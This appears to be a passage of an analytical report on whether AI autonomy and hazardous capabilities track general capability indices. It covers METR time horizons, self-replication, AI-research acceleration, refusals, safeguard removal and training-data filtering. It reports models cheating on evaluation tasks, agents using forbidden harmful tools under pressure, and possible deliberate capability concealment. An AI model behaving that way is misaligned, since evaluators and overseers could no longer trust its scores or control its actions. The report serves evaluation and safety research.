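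Single benchmarks mostly predicted METR's time horizons less well than the combined score did. The median R² was 0.62 across the 18 benchmarks that shared at least five models with METR's data. GPQA Diamond, the graduate science test, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten shared models. SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², meaning its predictions were worse than giving every model the average horizon. This is surprising for a programming test, though very few models had both scores.

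The capability score in this analysis did not use METR's results. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, the launch post for the public index, says that the index did not yet include METR's tests either. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists METR's time horizons among the index's 59 benchmarks, so repeating the comparison with the current index would be partly circular.

Release date is a bigger problem for the 0.85 figure, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.92. If horizons and general capability each correlated with release date at 0.90, their correlation after controlling for release date would be only about 0.59. Ho and colleagues compared how well their score and single benchmarks predict the horizon, but they did not include release date in the comparison.

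AB Statistical Consulting's *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports a much closer fit, with an R² above 0.99, between METR's time horizons and Anthropic's own version of the index, using index values read off a published chart. The same caution applies, because if the points are successive Claude models, as seems likely, almost any two measures that rose with each release would fit nearly as well.

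### Screens, roads and judgement

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, partly to test whether software was a special case.

| Domain | Horizon of the best models | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Software, contest mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | Doubling every 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
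| Tesla's self-driving | Estimated by a different method | Doubling about every 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Screen and browser work was about two years behind software. A horizon 50 times shorter is between five and six doublings behind, or about 28 ECI points by the rule of thumb, which is more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Poor tools may explain part of this, since inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined on OSWorld, a screen benchmark. Poor tools are less likely to explain the low scores on WebArena, where models could read the page's code instead of a picture of it.

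These figures are rough. For benchmarks that publish only an overall score, METR assumed the average β from its own tasks. The comparison also dates from mid-2025, and METR had too few domains with short horizons to say whether models would catch up in them. The lag still matters because a system operating without people would probably have to use websites, accounts and payment forms built for humans, so its horizon on software tasks could overstate how independently it can operate.

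In some domains, length is the wrong measure of difficulty. Models answered questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, probably because a longer video doesn't add steps to the question. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether o1 could do it. METR listed hazard tests, including CVE-Bench and ProtocolQA, among the benchmarks it still hoped to analyse this way.

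*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, covers skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Answers to these two tasks can't be checked automatically, which makes the tasks harder to train on and to score.

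### Self-replication and tests of AI research

On UK AISI's self-replication tasks, the best models' success rate rose from below 5% to above 60% in two years. Ordinary progress in general capability could explain this increase. Going from 5% to 60% multiplies the odds of success by about 28. At the pace that Ho and colleagues estimated, the best general scores rise by 16 to 32 ECI points in two years. Under the ECI equation, that rise would account for the whole increase if the benchmark's slope were between about 0.10 and 0.21, which would not be unusual for an ordinary test.

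The calculation shows only that self-replication need not have outpaced general capability. Measuring how closely the two are related would require scores for many models, not just the best ones at two dates. Because the tasks test separate steps, a model that passes 60% of them would complete a full replication much less than 60% of the time.

AI research tests are hard to separate from the general index. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, is one of the three task sets in METR's original suite, and METR's horizons are now an input to the ECI. Pimpale and colleagues forecast RE-Bench scores from chatbot ratings, a separate measure of general capability, but their forecast was too uncertain to show how closely research skill follows general capability.

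### Past the longest tasks

A time horizon is reliable only if the model fails enough tasks in the suite. The recent estimates below come from METR's data, as collected in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7 to 10.4) | 49 minutes (21 to 105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3 to 13.6) | 66 minutes (32 to 132) |
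| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3 to 60.6) | 70 minutes (27 to 170) |

Opus 4.6 has twice the 50% horizon of GPT-5.2 but almost the same 80% horizon. By the rule of thumb, it is 5 ECI points ahead based on the 50% horizon, but about level based on the 80% horizon. The upper limit of 60.6 hours is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which Lee explains left METR with little evidence of where its ability ends.

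AB Statistical Consulting used Anthropic's index to predict a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview, which is longer than any task in METR's suite. The longest task took 30 hours, and very few took more than 16. The predicted 80% horizon of 5.5 hours was still within the suite's range.

Cheating adds even more uncertainty. METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scores the attempts in which the model cheated. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap of about four and a half doublings, or 23 ECI points. That error is too large for any comparison with general capability to work, since a reader could conclude that autonomy had fallen behind or moved far ahead depending on which figure they picked.

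The choice of tasks also affects the trend. In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. Although the models had not changed, its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

The public ECI has been easier to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in the index accelerated in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizons accelerated by a smaller amount, 40%, that October. Up to September 2026, the best public ECI scores stayed close to the faster trend that began in 2024. They give no sign of another general acceleration, but it is unclear whether autonomy kept the same pace, because METR could no longer measure the best models well.

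Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons extrapolated from the ECI greatly exaggerate what models can do in real research, citing data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of internal tasks that OpenAI's models completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than the extrapolations predicted. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and people may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the figure down. But if Naam is right, the ECI and METR's horizons could agree perfectly and still overstate how autonomously models can do real work.

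### Using the index to look for acceleration

The concern about AI research skill is that models will speed up the development of their successors. One sign would be a faster rise in a general capability index, so Anthropic included the trajectory of its ECI, which is such an index, in the autonomy evaluations for Mythos Preview, alongside research tasks and a staff survey. Because this measure of danger is also the measure of general capability, it can't show whether one leads or lags the other.

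The online summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the calculation. Anthropic splits the series of scores at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up. For Mythos Preview, the ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

A range this wide is unsurprising with so few models. Anthropic found that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that trend line. If the model at the split was on the line and came out five months before Mythos Preview, the ratio is about 2.0. If it came out only two months before, the ratio is about 3.6, because the extra 5.8 points were gained in less time.

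A single model above the line may also be a one-off jump. Opus 4.7, released after Mythos Preview, was only about one point above the old trend, and Anthropic (2026) judged that Opus 4.8 did not go beyond Mythos Preview either. Anthropic's threshold is a speed-up that fits two years of progress into one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic said in August 2026 that it did not believe its models had reached that point.

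METR reached a different conclusion in November, after studying Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate of the speed-up was about 2 (range 1.3 to 3), and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

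The public and internal trends differ mainly because METR saw three unreleased models that were better than any public model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady pace. He thinks that interpretation doesn't hold once the internal models are included. Ajeya Cotra of METR takes the report to mean that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold.

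The evidence that progress sped up is stronger than the evidence for why. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, but Rodriguez notes that Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that figure. The measured speed-up also applies to tasks that are easy to score. It could have happened even if models still can't design a useful evaluation, since people at Anthropic continue to direct the research.

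### How much comes from shared content

METR's tasks have a lot in common with the benchmarks in the ECI, several of which test programming and agent work, and they also overlap with cyber tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that most of the candidate tasks that take people between 1.5 and 3.5 hours are capture-the-flag or machine-learning problems, and that only 14 tasks in METR's original analysis fell in that range. A developer that trained hard on those two skills could lengthen its models' time horizons without making them more independent in general.

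Shared software content probably explains only a little of the fit, however. GPQA Diamond has multiple-choice science questions and no software tasks, yet it reached an R² of 0.75, compared with 0.85 for the combined score. Part of that difference must come from the combined score averaging out noise across its many benchmarks. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models, but it suggests that the fit comes more from scores rising together over time than from shared subject matter.

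The format of the tests may matter more than their subject. Science questions, programming tasks and nearly all of METR's original tasks are self-contained and have answers that a computer can check. Developers can train on such tasks directly, which would raise the ECI and the horizons together. The two accelerations of 2024 therefore confirm each other less strongly than they appear to, because both could reflect the same improvement at checkable tasks.

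On tasks of that kind, autonomy tracks general capability, and there is no good evidence that it runs ahead. It lagged by about two years on tasks where models had to operate a computer through its screen. It still lags on research that requires judgement, though nobody can express that lag in ECI points without a scale for such tasks. For a regulator, a high general score is therefore good evidence that a model has a long time horizon on software tasks, but poor evidence that it could operate independently.

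## Refusals, filtered training data and weak elicitation

A model can score lower on a hazard test than its general capability predicts because it refuses to answer, because it never learned the material, or because the testers failed to bring out a skill it has. A model that refuses is still dangerous in the hands of anyone who can get round its safeguards, whereas a model that lacks the knowledge is less dangerous. If elicitation was weak, the low score shows only that the test was poor. Evaluators can't tell which cause applies from the score alone, but they often can with other evidence.

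| Cause | Typical sign in the data | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Many declined answers, with normal accuracy on the rest | Count refusals and test a version without safeguards |
| Missing knowledge | Wrong answers on one subject, with normal scores on others | Test a version without safeguards, which should still do badly, then supply the information in the prompt |
| Weak elicitation | Unfinished attempts, formatting errors or exhausted token budgets | Repeat the test with more tokens, better tools or more attempts |

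Models may also conceal capabilities on purpose, which these checks could miss.

### How refusals distort a correlation

Refusals cause measurement error when the aim is to estimate capability. More capable models are more likely to refuse, because developers tend to strengthen safeguards as their models become more capable. In this invented example, only the two most capable models refuse.

| Model | General index | Questions refused | Score if it answered everything | Recorded score |
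|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 115 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 120 | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 125 | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| D | 130 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| E | 135 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| F | 140 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| G | 145 | 70% | 60% | 18% |
| H | 150 | 80% | 80% | 16% |

The rank correlation between the general index and the hazard score is 0.33 with the recorded scores, but it would be 0.98 if every model answered every question. Someone who saw only the recorded scores might conclude that H was about as harmless as C, although H knows far more.

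Scoring only the answered questions restores the correlation of 0.98, provided the refused questions are no harder than the others. But models probably refuse the most hazardous questions most often, and those may also be the hardest. If we assume nothing about how hard the refused questions are, G's true score could be anywhere from 18% to 88% and H's from 16% to 96%, depending on how many of those questions each would have got right. When refusals are this common, counting them shows that the score is unreliable but can't correct it.

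Refusals also affect tests of harmless biology. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards, and nearly every combination refused the legitimate tasks more often. The two rates correlated at 0.91. LatchBio attributes this to safeguards reacting to words such as "pathogen" rather than to the underlying biology. Comparing a model's hazard score with its score in ordinary biology therefore doesn't remove the effect of refusals.

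Testers should also count requests blocked by a filter separately from those the model refuses, because a blocked request provides no evidence about the model's knowledge or whether it would have refused. OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks before GPT-5.5 could attempt or refuse them, while the model itself refused only 4%.

### The same models without safeguards

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* compares open models as released with versions whose safeguards the researchers removed. It measures hazardous knowledge with WMDP, whose questions models rarely refuse, and compliance as the share of openly dangerous requests that a model answers, according to an AI grader. The table shows the biology results for Llama-3 models. The researchers applied three removal procedures to all five sizes. The results without safeguards come from the procedure that represents a deliberate attempt to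 remove safeguards.

| Model size (parameters) | WMDP, safeguards on | WMDP, safeguards removed | Compliance, safeguards on | Compliance, safeguards removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% |
| 3 billion | 66% | 67% | 3% | 70% |
| 8 billion | 73% | 73% | 0% | 73% |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82% | 82% | 18% | 78% |
| 405 billion | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% |

Larger models had more hazardous knowledge, and removing the safeguards hardly changed how much they had. This means safety training had affected the models' willingness to answer rather than their knowledge. The paper reports that the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but Llama 3.1 70B complied with 39% of the biology requests, and the five models from Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 family complied with between 20% and 75%.

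The researchers multiply a model's knowledge by its compliance to estimate how much dangerous help it would actually give. In the published biology scores for five Qwen models, the rank correlation between this product and model size is −0.8 with safeguards on and 0.9 with them removed. With safeguards on, the smaller models looked more dangerous because they complied much more often, even though they knew less. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but the example shows that safeguards can reverse the apparent relation between size and hazard.

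The product is a rough measure because it applies a model's accuracy on harmless questions to dangerous requests. It will be too high if the model knows less about the dangerous material. Removing safeguards can also damage a model. In RAND's biology tests, some removal procedures lowered the quality of Llama's answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though its WMDP scores barely changed. Testers therefore need to check ordinary performance too.

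### Willingness does not follow capability

*PropensityBench* tries to measure willingness separately from skill. In each of its 5,874 scenarios, an AI agent has a workplace task and two tools that can supposedly complete it. The safe tool always returns an error. The other tool works, but the instructions forbid its use and explain the harm it would cause. Messages then put growing pressure on the agent, for example by shortening a deadline. The propensity score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool.

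Under pressure, the scores ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across 12 models, safe behaviour had a correlation of about 0.10 with general capability, measured by Elo rating, so general capability accounted for about 1% of the variation in safe behaviour. The 95% interval runs from about −0.50 to 0.64, so a moderate relation in either direction is possible. But the whole interval is below the correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 that Ren and colleagues found between WMDP and general capability among chat models.

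The results for individual models are more persuasive. Gemini 2.0 Flash used the forbidden tool in 4% of scenarios without pressure and 78% with it. OpenAI's o4-mini used the tool in 16% of scenarios when the tool's name sounded harmful and 59% when it sounded innocent. Each model's capabilities were the same in both conditions. Because willingness depends so heavily on the situation, a model's reluctance in one test is poor evidence that it can't do something or that it would refuse elsewhere.

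### Weak elicitation

Poor elicitation can lower a score as much as refusals do. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) collects several cases. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it on part of RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, but METR had obtained 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's score for the next model, Sonnet 3.7, was 0.24. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, although Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's.

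In another case, outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind raised a model's score on an AI research test from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts, which did not uncover a new skill. The higher score is the better guide only if users can tell which attempt succeeded. Stein-Perlman chose these cases because they were bad, so they show how large the error can be rather than how large it usually is.

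If every tester elicits capabilities equally badly, the scores will be too low, but the models may still rank in the right order and the scores may still correlate with general capability. If some developers try harder than others, the order will also change. A difference in token budget alone can change it, as the cyber tests showed.

The usual check for weak elicitation is to add tokens, tools and attempts until the score stops rising. Extra tokens should help little if the model never learned the facts it needs. But a search tool can supply those facts, so a higher score with search doesn't prove that the model had learned them.

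### Models that never learned the material

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence on missing knowledge in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in whether and how the researchers filtered hazardous biology out of that text.

The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000, which removed 8% to 9% of documents. The weak filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage a small AI classifier reviewed the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless, so the filter removed only about 5% of documents. Random guessing would score 25% on every WMDP row below.

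| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 41.2% |
| WMDP biology, without easily guessed questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 33.9% |
| WMDP biology, answer options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general benchmarks | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

The second row leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the third row, the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare the options. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on this test.

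On the full WMDP biology test, filtering lowered the score by 12 to 13 points, more than the gap between Llama-3's 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter models. General performance hardly changed. The average score rose with the weak filter, but the rise came mostly from a single reading test and is probably not a benefit of filtering. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same size and nearly the same training compute and general scores, so no one could have told from those measures how much less the filtered models knew about hazardous biology.

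The gap was also hard to close with further training. The filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training did. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute used.

Filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well with the abstract. A filtered model with a search tool might therefore recover much of what it lacks, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model.

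The experiment was also limited to small models, far from the frontier, and to multiple-choice hazard tests. Filtering seems to work better for precise knowledge found in few documents than for general tendencies such as producing toxic text.

### Later work and what developers disclose

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out a subject reduced performance on it more as the models grew. This suggests that larger models don't work out the missing material for themselves, but nobody has shown publicly that the trend continues in frontier models.

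Other researchers have tried to remove knowledge more precisely or more durably. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, because unwanted material often appears in otherwise harmless documents. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) confines biology knowledge to a dedicated part of the model and then erases that part. In a model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did, while losing the same amount of other knowledge.

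In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. In a 1-billion-parameter model, restoring that knowledge took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. Ordinary biology and medicine are only stand-ins for hazardous knowledge, but these results suggest developers can improve on simple filtering.

Developers already filter training data to some extent. The developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open, two models trained on biological sequences, left out many viral genomes or proteins. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, most leading AI laboratories use basic filtering. But when O'Brien and colleagues reviewed developers' public statements in 2025, they found that no developer had said precisely what it had removed, how much, or how well the filter had worked.

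Without those details, outsiders can't easily explain a low score. SecureBio's finding of dual-use blind spots in GPT-5.5 could reflect filtered data or refusals. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, by contrast, describes filters for personal data and sexual content and says that filters for individual harms will come later, so filtering is unlikely to explain Beam's low WMDP chemistry score.

Hazardous knowledge correlates strongly with general capability in models trained the usual way, but this does not show that a capable model must have that knowledge. If a developer effectively filtered a frontier model's training data, a regulator relying on the model's general capability index would overestimate its hazardous knowledge. To justify treating the model as less hazardous, the developer would need to show that its low hazardous-knowledge score persisted without safeguards and with strong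 elicitation, and report how it performed when it could search for the missing information.
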